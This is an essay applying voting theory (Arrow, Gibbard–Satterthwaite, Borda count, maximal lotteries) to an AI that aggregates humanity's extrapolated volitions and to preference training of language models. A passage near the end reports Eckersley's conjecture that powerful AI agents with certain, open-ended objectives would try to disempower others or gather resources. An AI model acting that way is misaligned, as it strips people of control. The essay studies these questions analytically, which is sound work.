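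According to *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021), the French Academy of Sciences tried Jean-Charles de Borda's method and gave it up for this reason. Borda replied, "My scheme is intended for only honest men."

Allan Gibbard in 1973 and the economist Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 independently proved that other methods have the same weakness. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem is about rules that pick a single option, whereas Arrow's theorem is about rules that produce a whole ranking. In *Gibbard Satterthwaite theorem*, Demuynck (2026) gives a version with two conditions. *Unanimity* requires the rule to pick any option that everyone ranks first. A rule is *strategy-proof* if no one can get a better result by misreporting their preferences. If there are at least three options and people may hold any strict ranking, a rule that meets both conditions has a dictator, whose favourite always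 wins. With only two options, majority voting is strategy-proof, because voting for the option you like less can only help it win.

### An AI that collects no ballots

Under CEV, an AI would work out people's volitions instead of asking them for rankings. Yudkowsky imagined it doing this from a complete readout of their brains or from an approximate model of their minds. If someone planned to lie about L, the readout would contain both the plan and the real preference, so the AI would in effect have the honest voters that Borda wanted.

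Would-be liars also need to know how other people will vote. *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* mentions that under the Borda count with a fixed tie-break, if a voter knows nothing about the other ballots, any lie that could help them could also hurt them. Before the extrapolation, people would not even know their own idealized rankings, let alone everyone else's.

Developers of today's language models, by contrast, do ask people which answers they prefer. The standard training method works roughly like a Borda count, so a rater who cared how the model turned out could gain by telling the same kind of lie as the 25 per cent.

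If reading volitions makes lying impossible, CEV's designers could choose whichever rule works best with honest inputs. But the theorem can also be stated without reference to lying.

### The same theorem without liars

In 1977, Eitan Muller and Satterthwaite replaced strategy-proofness with a condition called *monotonicity*. Suppose the rule picks option a, and then some people's rankings change. If everyone still prefers a to every option they preferred it to before, the rule must still pick a. The Muller–Satterthwaite theorem is that with three or more options, only dictatorships satisfy both monotonicity and unanimity. In *A Topological Proof of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem*, Baryshnikov and Root (2023) prove this theorem and then use it to derive the older Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem.

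The Borda count violates monotonicity in the example above. When the 25 per cent change from K, L, W to L, K, W, nobody's opinion of W falls relative to anything else, yet W loses. This is the same change of ranking as the profitable lie. A rule that violates monotonicity always makes some lie profitable, and vice versa. Suppose one person's ranking changes without a falling relative to anything else, but the winner changes from a to b. If she originally preferred b, she could have got it by pretending to hold the new ranking. If she originally preferred a, she still does, so she can now get it by pretending to hold the old one.

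The reverse also holds. Suppose Ann prefers b to a, gets a if she is honest, and gets b if she lies. If she instead ranked b first and a second, monotonicity would require the rule to pick a, because every option below a in her honest ranking is still below it. Monotonicity would also require the rule to pick b, because every option below b in her false ranking is still below it. The rule can't pick both, so it isn't monotonic.

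Monotonicity has advantages even if everyone is honest. Suppose an AI extrapolates people for ten years of reflection and chooses L. It then extrapolates them for another year, and L gains ground with some people and loses ground with no one. If the AI now switched to W, the change would be hard to explain to L's supporters. Monotonicity also protects the choice from some errors, such as mispredicting how people would order two futures they both rank above L.

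The three-group example shows how much the condition demands. Suppose a monotonic rule picks L, and then W drops to the bottom of everyone's ranking. L has not fallen behind anything, so the rule must still pick it. But 60 per cent of people now put K first, and only 40 per cent put L first. The same thing happens whichever future the rule picks:

| Future the rule picks | Future that drops to the bottom | Now put the rule's pick first | Now put the other future first |
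|---|---|---|---|
| L | W | 40 per cent | 60 per cent |
| W | K | 35 per cent | 65 per cent |
| K | L | 25 per cent | 75 per cent |

In each case, a minority wins a contest that has narrowed to two futures. If we also assume unanimity, we can divide the winning group and repeat this kind of argument until only one person is left, as in the proof of Arrow's theorem.

How worrying this is depends on which part of monotonicity one cares about. It seems clearly wrong for a future to lose because people came to like it more, and the Borda count never lets that happen. But it violates the other part, which requires the choice to ignore how people rank the other futures among themselves. This requirement is close to independence, so people who reject independence will probably reject it too. For them, the Muller–Satterthwaite theorem is no objection to an AI that reads volitions accurately.

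### Changing what the AI will read

People who can't lie to the AI might change their own preferences instead. Suppose the supporters of K cultivate a love of liberty until they actually rank the futures L, K, W. The AI would read this ranking correctly, and under the Borda count L would win instead of W, which is a better result by their original preferences. Strategy-proofness only compares the results of two rankings, so it doesn't matter whether the second is a lie or a real change in preferences. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem therefore implies that any rule that respects unanimity and has no dictator will sometimes reward this kind of self-modification. Unlike rescaling one's utilities, self-modification can work even if the AI uses only rankings.

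Extrapolation makes it harder, because the supporters of K would have to change what they would want after knowing more and thinking longer, which may be very different from what they want now. Talking themselves into a false belief about liberty wouldn't work, because the "knew more" clause would correct it. The clause about being "more the people we wished we were" might also undo a change that someone later regretted. But some changes lead people to approve of having changed. Someone who spends twenty years in a strict religious or political community may come to wish he were even more devoted to it, and extrapolation could then strengthen what the community taught him.

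He could also try to shape other people's values. In the discussion of *A Difficulty in the Concept of CEV*, a commenter called hairyfigment hoped that extrapolating only people who exist before the AI would rule out brainwashing people for this purpose. Yudkowsky's proposal does start from the people alive when the AI begins its work, so no one could raise a new generation of supporters afterwards, but people who saw the AI coming could start earlier. The AI might try to discount values instilled for strategic reasons, but it would have to distinguish them from the values that parents, schools and churches have always tried to pass on, often in the sincere hope of changing the future.

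The outcome also depends on how many people hold each set of values. If the AI chose the future with the most first places, L would beat W by 40 to 35 in the three-group example. W would win if its group of supporters grew by more than a seventh and the other groups stayed the same size. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem does not cover changes in group size, because it assumes a fixed population. Even a strategy-proof rule could reward people for having more children who share their values, or for making copies of minds if the AI counts copies as people.

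Someone could also influence the result without changing any person. Suppose they add a future L′ that is almost identical to L, and everyone ranks it just below L. With four options, the Borda count gives three points for a first place, two for a second and one for a third. L now gets 205 points, W and K get 145 each, and L′ gets 105. L wins, although W won before and nobody has changed their mind. Halpern and colleagues describe the same problem in training language models, where near-identical answers are common because a model can word one answer in many ways. An AI comparing futures would have to decide how many versions of each to consider, and whoever made that decision could affect which future won.

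### Bargaining inside the extrapolation

People could also become strategic during the extrapolation, while they "grow up farther together". If the extrapolated people knew everything relevant, they would know that an AI was going to act on their final views and how it would combine them. They would also know one another's rankings, so lying would not carry the risk it does for real voters, who lack that knowledge. For some voting rules, finding a lie that gets a voter a better outcome can be too hard even for a computer in the worst cases, but that is less reassuring when the voters can think much faster than we do.

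People still couldn't lie to the AI, but they could try to bluff one another. If the supporters of K convinced everyone that liberty would end in disaster, some supporters of L would really change their minds, and the AI would read their new views accurately. Such a bluff should fail if everyone knows the facts. Threats are harder to rule out, because a threat that someone would carry out can work even on fully informed people.

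Yudkowsky allowed that CEV might exclude some kinds of social influence as not worth extrapolating, such as a search for the most appealing trash-talk TV show. The designers could try to exclude threats in the same way, but they would need to distinguish argument from pressure. They could also hide from the extrapolated people that anything depends on their views. That would remove the motive for strategy, but it would withhold a fact that might make people think more carefully.

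### When honest persuasion backfires

Even people who only offer sincere arguments can have a reason to keep quiet. Suppose again that the AI chooses the future with the most first places, so L wins with 40 per cent. The supporters of K, who rank the futures K, L, W, persuade a fifth of L's supporters to adopt their ranking. L now has 32 per cent, K has 33 and W has 35, so W wins and the persuaders get their last choice instead of their second. Waseda University's *Novel Challenges to the Interaction between “Deliberation” and “Voting”* (2023) illustrates the same problem with a town voting on what to build. Without discussion, the town would choose a park, but after the park's supporters persuade others, it builds a road.

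Adachi, Chung and Kurihara (2023), in *(The Impossibility of) Deliberation-Consistent Social Choice*, asked whether any rule could avoid such results. They considered three conditions:

- *Non-Negative Response toward Democratic Deliberation*: if some people change their preferences towards those of others, the result must not leave everyone who persuaded them worse off than without the discussion.
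- *Weak Pareto*: the rule never picks an option if everyone prefers some other option to it.
- *No Universal Vetoer*: no single person has sweeping power to block options, whatever the others want.

They proved that no rule satisfies all three conditions. The first is weaker than strategy-proofness, so their theorem also covers rules that sometimes reward lying.

A case with one persuader shows the connection with strategy-proofness. Suppose Ann persuades Ben, who changes his mind only about pairs on which they disagreed, and the result changes from a to b. If the rule is strategy-proof, Ben must have preferred a before, or he could have gained by pretending to be persuaded. He must prefer b now, or he could gain by hiding his change of mind. Ben therefore switched from preferring a to preferring b, and because he changed his mind only where he disagreed with Ann, she must prefer b too.

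Adachi and colleagues found two ways to satisfy the condition about persuaders, but both have serious drawbacks. One is to weaken Pareto so that the rule must respect unanimity only about which option is best. For example, the AI could keep a default unless everyone puts the same future first. Persuasion can then replace the default only with a future that the persuaders like best. The drawback is that the AI would keep the default even if everyone preferred both L and W to it, as long as they disagreed about which of the two was better.

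This rule also shows why the condition is weaker than strategy-proofness. If everyone except Ann puts L first, and Ann prefers W to L and L to the default, she can gain by claiming that L is her favourite.

The other way is to require only that there be no dictator. That allows a rule under which one person always gets their best or second-best option, whatever everyone else wants. Few people would accept such a rule for all of humanity.

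The problem for CEV is partly about incentives. People who knew that their arguments might backfire could withhold them, and the extrapolation would then leave out some of the influence that Yudkowsky wanted to include. Keeping people ignorant of the rule would solve that, but it would still be odd for an AI to turn against a group's wishes because the group's arguments had convinced more people.

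### Rules that give no reason to lie

The impossibility depends on letting people hold any ranking. As List and colleagues point out, Moulin showed in 1980 that strategy-proof choice is possible when preferences are single-peaked along a line. The simplest of his rules uses only each person's favourite and picks the median.

To see why lying doesn't help, suppose Ann's favourite is to the right of the median. If she names any other point to the right of the median, the median stays where it is. If she names a point to the left, the median either stays the same or moves left, farther from what she wants. The same argument works for people whose favourites are to the left of the median, and someone whose favourite is the median already has what she wants.

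Moulin's other rules add phantom favourites at fixed points before taking the median. Suppose options L, W and K lie on a line in that order, and 40 per cent of people favour L, 35 per cent favour W and 25 per cent favour K. The median is W. Adding 30 phantoms at L for every hundred real people would give L 70 of the 130 favourites, which moves the median to L. People would still have no reason to lie, but the designers would have influenced the result by choosing where to put the phantoms.

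They also have to fix the line beforehand. Suppose that the AI instead looks for the line that fits the most people and then picks the median favourite on it, and that people hold these rankings:

| Share of people | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 per cent | L | W | K |
| 35 per cent | W | K | L |
| 40 per cent | K | W | L |

The line from L through W to K fits everyone's true ranking, and W is the median favourite. But if the last group falsely claims to rank K first, L second and W third, that line fits only 60 per cent of people. The line from L through K to W fits 75 per cent, so the AI uses it instead, and the median favourite becomes K. If the AI had fixed the line from L through W to K in advance, W would have remained the median favourite, because the group's stated favourite is K whether or not it lies.

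When the line is fixed, the median rule also gives people no reason to change their own favourites, so it would be useful even to an AI that could read minds. But someone could still shift the median by raising more people whose favourites are at one end of the line.

Other restrictions may not help at all. Even if an AI only had to deal with profiles in which no future is worse than another for everyone, a strategy-proof rule that can pick at least three different options would still have a dictator, as Campbell and Kelly (2015) proved in *Strategy-proofness on the Non-Paretian Subdomain*.

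The remaining possibility is to use chance. In 1977 Gibbard studied rules that turn people's rankings into a lottery over the options. He called a rule strategy-proof if no lie could raise anyone's expected utility, however strong the preferences behind their ranking. He proved that every strategy-proof rule amounts to drawing at random from a set of simpler rules, in each of which either only one person's ranking affects the result or only two options can win. With three or more options, if the rule must also give no chance to any option when everyone prefers the same alternative, the only rules left are *random dictatorships*, which draw one person at random, with probabilities fixed in advance, and choose that person's favourite.

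If everyone is equally likely to be drawn, L has a 40 per cent chance of winning the three-group example, W 35 per cent and K 25 per cent. Nobody can gain by naming a different favourite, since their answer matters only if the AI draws them. In the 2013 discussion, the commenter jacobt called this method, also known as random ballot, the only reasonable non-strategic voting system they knew of.

The main fault of random dictatorship is that it ignores compromises. Suppose half of humanity ranks the futures L, W, K, the other half ranks them K, W, L, and everyone scores their best future at 1, W at 0.9 and their worst at 0. Everyone would prefer W for certain to a coin toss between L and K, which is worth only 0.5 to each of them, but a random dictatorship never chooses W. If 1 per cent of people want a hell for everyone else, it also gives them a 1 per cent chance of creating one. People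 would always have a reason to raise more supporters of their favourite future, because each new one would slightly increase its chance of winning, however far behind it was.

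## If a condition must go, which one, and at what cost?

Drawing one person at random would settle the three-group example, in which 40 per cent of people rank the futures L, W, K, 35 per cent rank them W, K, L and 25 per cent rank them K, L, W. So would many other rules, but they give different answers and break different conditions:

| Rule | Result | Arrow condition it gives up |
|---|---|---|
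| Plurality (most first places wins) | L | Independence |
| Borda count | W | Independence |
| Majority voting, ignoring the weakest majority | L | Independence |
| Random choice of a person | L 40 per cent, W 35, K 25 | Non-dictatorship, after the draw |
| Maximal lottery | L 50 per cent, W 20, K 30 | Social ordering |

Two other options don't appear in the table. An AI could leave some futures unranked, or its designers could drop unrestricted domain if they knew that extrapolation never produces such a profile.

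The third rule ignores the narrowest of the three majorities, the 60 to 40 majority for K over L. The other two give the ranking L, W, K. The Kemeny–Young rule gives the same ranking here, because that ranking reverses 120 pairwise preferences for every hundred people, and every other ranking reverses at least 130.

Removing one future from the list shows that the first three rules violate independence. The Borda count picks W, but without K, L beats W by 65 to 35. The other two rules pick L, but without W, K beats L by 60 to 40. Any rule that lets the majority decide between two futures violates independence here, because whichever future wins, one of the others would beat it if the third were removed.

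### Who writes the list of futures

An election has an official list of candidates, but an AI choosing for humanity, or its designers, would have to write the list of options, because nobody could describe every possible future. Under the Borda count, whoever writes the list in the three-group example can get any result they like without misreporting anyone's wishes. The full list gives W, leaving out K gives L, and leaving out W gives K.

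Independence alone would not stop the list's author from influencing the result. Majority voting satisfies independence, but when majority preferences among three futures form a cycle, the winner on a list of two depends on which future was left off. A rule must also satisfy social ordering, so that removing one future leaves the others in the same order. By Arrow's theorem, a rule with both properties has a dictator if it also respects unanimous preferences and handles every profile. Avoiding a dictator therefore means leaving the list's author some influence, unless extrapolation narrows the range of profiles the rule must handle.

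The designers could still limit that influence. Halpern and colleagues describe a method that Ariel Procaccia and others developed to guard against near-copies when training language models. Each answer's weight depends on how much of the space of possible answers lies closer to it than to any other answer on the list. Near-copies lie close together, so they share the weight of one region. Suppose L′ is a near-copy of L, and every group is evenly split over which of the two is better. An ordinary Borda count of all four futures gives L 155 points and W 145, so adding the copy makes W lose. If L and L′ count half each, W is ahead again.

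This defence requires a measure of how similar two futures are. A designer who thought all free societies were similar but distinguished many kinds of prosperity would give the free societies less weight. The weights also cannot account for a future that the list omits.

### Should a third option ever matter?

*Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition* (Maskin 2024) gives one argument for independence and one against it. The argument for independence is that it prevents spoilers. In an example loosely based on the 2016 Republican primaries, 40 per cent of voters rank the candidates Trump, Kasich, Rubio, 25 per cent rank them Rubio, Kasich, Trump, and 35 per cent rank them Kasich, Trump, Rubio. Trump wins under plurality, although 60 per cent prefer Kasich to him. If Rubio's supporters moved Rubio to last place, Kasich would have 60 per cent of the first places and would win. Nobody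 would have changed their mind about Kasich and Trump, so independence requires a rule that ranks Kasich above Trump in the second case to do so in the first.

The argument against independence is that it makes a voting rule ignore evidence about how strongly people feel. Suppose 45 per cent of people rank three options x, z, y and 55 per cent rank them y, x, z. The Borda count puts x first, with 145 points to 110 for y. If the 45 per cent move z to the bottom, y rises to 155 points and wins. Independence forbids this change of winner because nobody has changed their ranking of x against y. Maskin thinks the change is reasonable, because ranking z between x and y suggests a stronger preference for x over y than ranking z last.

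His reasoning works even for an observer who knows almost nothing. Suppose the three options are worth 10, 6 and 1 to someone, but the observer doesn't know which is which. If the person ranks z between x and y, the gap between x and y is 9. The gap is 5 if she ranks z above both, and 4 if she ranks it below both. The same holds for any three different values, as long as the observer has no prior reason to expect one option to be worth more than another.

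Maskin therefore proposes a weaker condition, modified independence, under which the collective ranking of two options may depend only on how each person orders them and how many other options each person places between them. Plurality still fails, because Rubio's position changes the result even though his supporters never place him between Kasich and Trump. The Borda count passes, and Maskin proves that it is the only rule that does so while also treating all people alike, treating all options alike and meeting a few conditions that nearly every familiar rule satisfies.

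His proof relies on a continuous mass of voters, and Barokas and Nitzan (2025), in *Borda rule and arrow's independence condition in finite societies*, extend the result to finite numbers of voters. Gendler (2024), in *Good election rules with more than three candidates are Borda*, uses fewer conditions to show that, with four or more options, the Borda count is the only rule that satisfies modified independence, treats all people alike and all options alike, and respects unanimous preferences. For three options, however, Gendler (2024), in *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions*, constructs rules that meet Maskin's condition but are far from the Borda count. An AI would compare many more than three futures, so weakening independence in this way would replace Arrow's impossibility with a single recommended rule, the Borda count.

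The recommendation does little to restrain whoever writes the list of options. Maskin treats an option left off the list as if everybody ranked it last. In the three-group example, 35 per cent of people rank K between W and L. Moving K to last place changes the number of options between W and L in their rankings, so his condition allows L to overtake W. Maskin says that modified independence prevents spoilers, but he has in mind options that change the result by taking first-place rankings, as Rubio did. A near-copy of L changes the result by coming between L and W in the rankings of people who prefer L to W.

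His argument about evidence also fails when somebody chooses the options to influence the result. If a designer adds L′ because it resembles L, its position between L and W is no evidence of how strongly anyone prefers L to W, and an observer who knew why L′ was added would discount that position.

### An auction with equal budgets

Yudkowsky has argued that independence lacks moral force. In the comments on *A Difficulty in the Concept of CEV*, he imagined an auction in which everyone has the same amount of money to spend on outcomes, so nobody can be a utility monster. He saw no obvious reason to let people pay to make things happen but not to prevent them. If they can do both, an option that was never going to win still affects how much they have left to spend.

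Suppose Ann and Cara want L, Ben wants W and Dan wants K, and each has 100 units to spend in the auction. Ann and Cara dread K, so they each spend 60 on blocking it, which together defeats Dan's 100. That leaves them 80 between them to spend on L. Ben doesn't mind K, so he spends all 100 on W and wins. If K were impossible, Ann and Cara would spend 200 on L and win. Nobody's view of L and W differs between the two cases, so the auction violates independence. The result still seems fair, because in the first case Ann and Cara also had K to fear and chose to spend some of their influence on preventing it.

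The example makes a good case that breaking independence need not be unjust. It also shows how someone could exploit the auction. If Ben controlled the list, he could add a future that Ann and Cara dread and let them use up their budgets on stopping it, as long as someone like Dan really wanted it.

The post itself also suggested weakening independence. Its author was more reluctant to give up transitivity, because an AI with cyclic preferences could accept a series of bets it was certain to lose.

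Greaves and Lederman, who also favour giving up independence, know of no positive argument for keeping it when combining idealized preferences about whose life is better. Voting theorists worry that rules without it encourage people to misreport their preferences, but Greaves and Lederman are asking what follows from the preferences people really have. An AI that read volitions accurately wouldn't have to rely on reports either. But it would still need a list of futures to compare, and without independence, someone could change how it ranks two futures by adding or removing others, even if nobody lied about their preferences.

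### How badly do rules fail in practice?

A rule violates one of Arrow's conditions if it fails on even a single profile, regardless of how often or how badly it fails. *Quantitative Relaxations of Arrow's Axioms* (Sana, Wells and colleagues, 2025) replaces this pass-or-fail test with two scores between 0 and 1.

The first score measures stability. The researchers remove each option in turn, apply the rule again and count the swaps of neighbouring options needed to turn the old ranking of the remaining options into the new one. A rule scores 1 if no removal changes the order of the remaining options and 0 if every removal reverses it.

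The second score replaces unanimity, which is rare in real elections, with respect for majorities. It is based on the pair of options on which the smallest share of people, *M*, agrees with the collective ranking. If *M* is at least half, the score is 1. Otherwise the score is *M*/(1 − *M*), which falls to 0 when everyone disagrees with the collective ranking on that pair. In terms of the two scores, Arrow's theorem is that only a dictatorship always scores 1 on stability and more than 0 on majorities.

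Sana and colleagues compared the Borda count with four other rules on 1,070 Scottish local elections and on simulated ones. The other rules were plurality, two rules that count how often a candidate appears in the top two or top three, and the single transferable vote, which Scotland uses. The Borda count most often had the highest scores for both stability and majorities. In one ward in Renfrewshire, all five rules put the same candidate first, but the Borda count scored 0.93 for stability and 1 for majorities, while plurality scored 0.80 and 0.44.

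In the three-group example, the Borda count does worse than plurality on both measures. It ranks the futures W, L, K, and removing either K or W reverses the other two, so it scores only one third for stability. Only 35 per cent of people prefer W to L, so Borda scores 0.54 on the second measure. Plurality ranks them L, W, K and scores two thirds on both. Two thirds is the best possible score for majorities on this profile, and Sana and colleagues prove that successively ignoring the weakest majorities always achieves the best score on that measure.

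The Scottish results are a good reason to use the Borda count for the next thousand local elections, but they are less reassuring for an AI because it will apply its rule to only one profile, which could be an exception like this one.

Sana and colleagues also avoid the common practice of calling Arrow's conditions standards of fairness. People often call a system fair if it gives large minorities some representation, which can conflict with stability and respect for majorities.

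### Leaving the choice to chance

Arrow's theorem is about rules that always return the same ranking for the same profile. The commenter jacobt pointed out in the 2013 discussion that it doesn't cover procedures that use chance. If an AI draws a person at random and adopts their whole ranking, that ranking is complete and respects every unanimous preference. The chance that L ends up above W is 65 per cent however people rank K, so a version of independence also holds. One person's ranking still decides everything, though nobody knows beforehand whose.

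A maximal lottery uses majority margins instead. To compare two lotteries, we draw a future from each and calculate the average majority margin for one over the other. A lottery is maximal if it never loses such a comparison. In the three-group example, the majority margins are 30 points for L over W, 50 for W over K and 20 for K over L. The lottery that gives L 50 per cent, W 20 and K 30 ties with choosing L for certain, because on average it loses 0.2 × 30 = 6 points when it draws W and gains 0.3 × 20 = 6 when it draws K. It also ties with choosing W or K for certain.

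Each future's chance in the lottery is proportional to the margin of the vote between the other two. W, the Borda winner, has the smallest chance because the vote between K and L is the closest. The lottery gives up social ordering, since it never turns the majority cycle into a ranking.

When one future beats every other in a majority vote, the maximal lottery chooses it for certain. So if 99 per cent of people want the same heaven and 1 per cent want a hell, the maximal lottery gives the hell no chance, unlike a random draw. But people can sometimes gain by misrepresenting or changing their preferences under a maximal lottery, which they can never do under a random draw.

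The case for a lottery is clearest when the three groups are the same size. A rule that always gives the same result must then arbitrarily favour some group or some future in order to choose. A lottery gives each group an equal chance, which is fair before the draw.

If the lottery picks K, 75 per cent of people will get an outcome they like less than W, even though the draw was honest. Luck tends to even out over thousands of small decisions, so each group gets its way about as often as its size would suggest. That can't happen with a single irreversible decision about humanity's future, so a lottery is easier to defend for choices that people can later undo. Where different futures can exist side by side, an AI could avoid the gamble by giving the three groups shares of the available resources that match their chances in the lottery: 40, 35 and 25 per cent.

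### When people agree for opposite reasons

Weak Pareto is the hardest condition to give up because it is the one that connects the result to what people want. An AI that always ranked L above W above K, regardless of anyone's volition, would satisfy Arrow's other four conditions. Similarly, without the requirement to respect unanimous preferences, the other conditions in Gendler's theorem also permit a reversed Borda count, which ranks the least popular option first, and a rule that ties every option.

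Still, we might doubt a unanimous preference that rests on conflicting reasons. Suppose everyone knows that ending all social pressure to be religious would leave fewer but more sincere believers. Devout people prefer this future because they value only freely chosen faith. Committed atheists prefer it because there would be less faith. The "knew more" clause won't change their agreement, since nobody has the facts wrong.

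If an AI acted on this agreement, the devout and the atheists would each get a future they prefer for reasons they would still endorse after reflection. One could object that the agreement is a coincidence and shows no common view for the AI to act on. But an AI that refused on those grounds would leave both groups worse off by their own standards because they lacked a shared reason, which neither group asked for. Greaves and Lederman similarly find it hard to see how a theory that bases well-being on preferences could ignore a preference that everyone has.

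Unanimity is more doubtful when people agree because of conflicting guesses. If some questions remain open after extrapolation, people may still disagree about probabilities, and two men could agree to a duel because each expects to win. The AI might then reasonably respect people's shared preferences about outcomes but not their shared preference for a gamble.

An AI would gain very little freedom by giving up weak Pareto, because billions of people will rarely agree unanimously on anything controversial. Hollender and Kraiczy note that the people who rate language models rarely agree unanimously either, but think the condition matters more when the "voters" are a few principles such as honesty and harmlessness.

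### An AI that stays uncertain

The designers could build the conflict into the AI's goals instead of choosing a rule that resolves every conflict. In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, Eckersley argues that systems making high-stakes decisions should not have an objective that ranks every outcome. The argument starts from theorems in population ethics, where plausible principles for comparing populations of different sizes and levels of happiness lead to cycles. Eckersley thinks Arrow's theorem may not apply to AI systems, because they might be able to compare different people's preferences. But the argument against ranking every outcome applies to any cycle, including a majority cycle.

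In one version, the AI treats some pairs of outcomes as impossible to compare. Eckersley proves that it must then treat at least two pairs in a cycle this way. If it accepted that L is better than W and W is better than K, transitivity would imply that L is better than K, so it could not treat only L and K as impossible to compare.

In the other version, the AI assigns probabilities to different rankings. Every consistent ranking goes against at least one of the three majorities in the example, so the chances of going against each majority must add up to at least 100 per cent, and at least one must be a third or more. In a longer cycle, the largest chance can be smaller. With ten steps, it can be as low as 10 per cent.

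An uncertain AI still has to decide what to do. Eckersley suggests that it could do nothing, ask people for guidance, choose at random, look harder for an option that is clearly better, treat the options as equally good, or do research that might settle the question. He admits that none of these is ideal. An AI that assigns each action a probability of being best could take the most probable one if it leads by a wide enough margin, and otherwise ask for supervision.

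The proposal doesn't fit extrapolated volition very well. Probabilities make sense if there is a correct ranking that the AI hasn't found yet. In the three-group example, the AI knows exactly what everyone wants, and more research would only confirm that they disagree. It could use the sizes of the groups as probabilities, but drawing a ranking that way is the same as picking a person at random and using their ranking. Asking for guidance doesn't help much either, because extrapolation was supposed to supply the answers people would give on reflection.

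Eckersley's other reason for uncertainty doesn't depend on uncertainty resolving the disagreement. He conjectures that powerful agents with completely certain, open-ended objectives will nearly always try to disempower others, because others might get in their way. He also conjectures that uncertain agents will do so only when others threaten a wide range of objectives. Neither conjecture has been proved. An uncertain AI might tolerate more independence in others, but it might also seek control of more resources to investigate what it should do.

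### What developers choose today

Developers of language models face the same choice of rule whenever the people rating answers disagree, and their usual methods give up independence. According to Halpern and colleagues, standard reward training produces a Borda-like ranking, which favours answers that most people find acceptable over answers that a narrower majority prefers but others strongly dislike. Critics object that this ranking can reward bland answers.

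Many developers first replace the ratings of each pair of answers with the majority's preference. The training then approximates the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many others they beat and would leave L, W and K tied. The next stage of training can turn small differences in score into large differences in behaviour. With strong enough optimization, even W's lead of 110 points to 105 under the Borda count could make a model produce W almost every time.

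A newer method, Nash learning from human feedback, treats training as a game between two versions of the model, without reducing people's preferences to a single score. Each version is trained to produce answers that people prefer to the other's, with the aim of doing as well as possible against the strongest opponent. For one prompt with a finite set of answers, and without the usual penalty for drifting from the original model, the solution is exactly the maximal lottery. A model trained this way would answer a question like the three-group example with L half the time, W a fifth of the time and K the rest.

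Language models already choose their answers partly at random and answer many millions of questions, so the objection about irreversible draws matters less for them. Adding exact copies of an answer to the list also doesn't change the lottery, though adding near-copies can.

Halpern and colleagues report that Nash learning also has an advantage in total utility. If people choose between answers as the standard model assumes, and each contributes one comparison, no method can guarantee a better worst case than Nash learning, apart from small terms that matter less as people's choices become more consistent. In the limit of consistent choices, the worst case for standard reward training is at least about twice as bad as for Nash learning. The result assumes that everyone's utilities lie between 0 and 1, so it depends on how utilities are normalized.

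Some developers avoid choosing one rule for everyone by training several reward models or adapting a model to each user. This works for answers that only one person reads, but not for decisions that apply to everyone.

### Is the choice ever purely technical?

Some parts of the problem can be settled without taking sides in a moral dispute. If people rating an answer are all trying to judge the same fact and sometimes make mistakes, combining their ratings is a statistical problem. Once the designers have chosen a set of conditions, mathematics can determine the rest, as Gendler's theorem does for the Borda count. And if a reward model is too simple to fit the data, and so ranks an answer below another that everyone likes less, engineers can treat that as a defect.

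But mathematics doesn't determine which conditions the designers should start from. Halpern and colleagues argue that treating reward training as pure estimation hides a choice about whose preferences prevail when people disagree. A designer who picks the Borda count puts broad acceptability ahead of protection against a manipulated list, while one who picks a maximal lottery gives up a definite ranking to respect a majority's preference over each pair. Designers who use a standard method without thinking about it make such a choice too.

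The designers might hope to avoid these decisions by asking people which rule they want. Abramowitz and Mattei (2025) point out in *Axiomatic Choice* that people care about how decisions get made as well as the results. They treat conditions like Arrow's as positions people can hold. Someone might insist on a particular procedure whatever it chooses, while someone else might accept any procedure that leads to a particular outcome. People's extrapolated volitions would presumably include such views, so an AI could try to combine these views first.

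That would not remove the problem. Abramowitz and Mattei show that when people insist on particular procedures, combining their demands case by case can produce an overall rule whose decisions violate the combined demand. If the three groups care only about results and know the profile, each will rank the rules by the futures they pick. A majority of 65 per cent will prefer plurality, which picks L, to the Borda count, which picks W. Another majority will prefer the Borda count to any rule that picks K, and a third majority will prefer a rule that picks K to plurality, so the cycle returns. If people had to choose before learning the profile, they could not favour a rule for its result, but those who feared a manipulated list and those who wanted strong preferences to count for more could still choose different rules.
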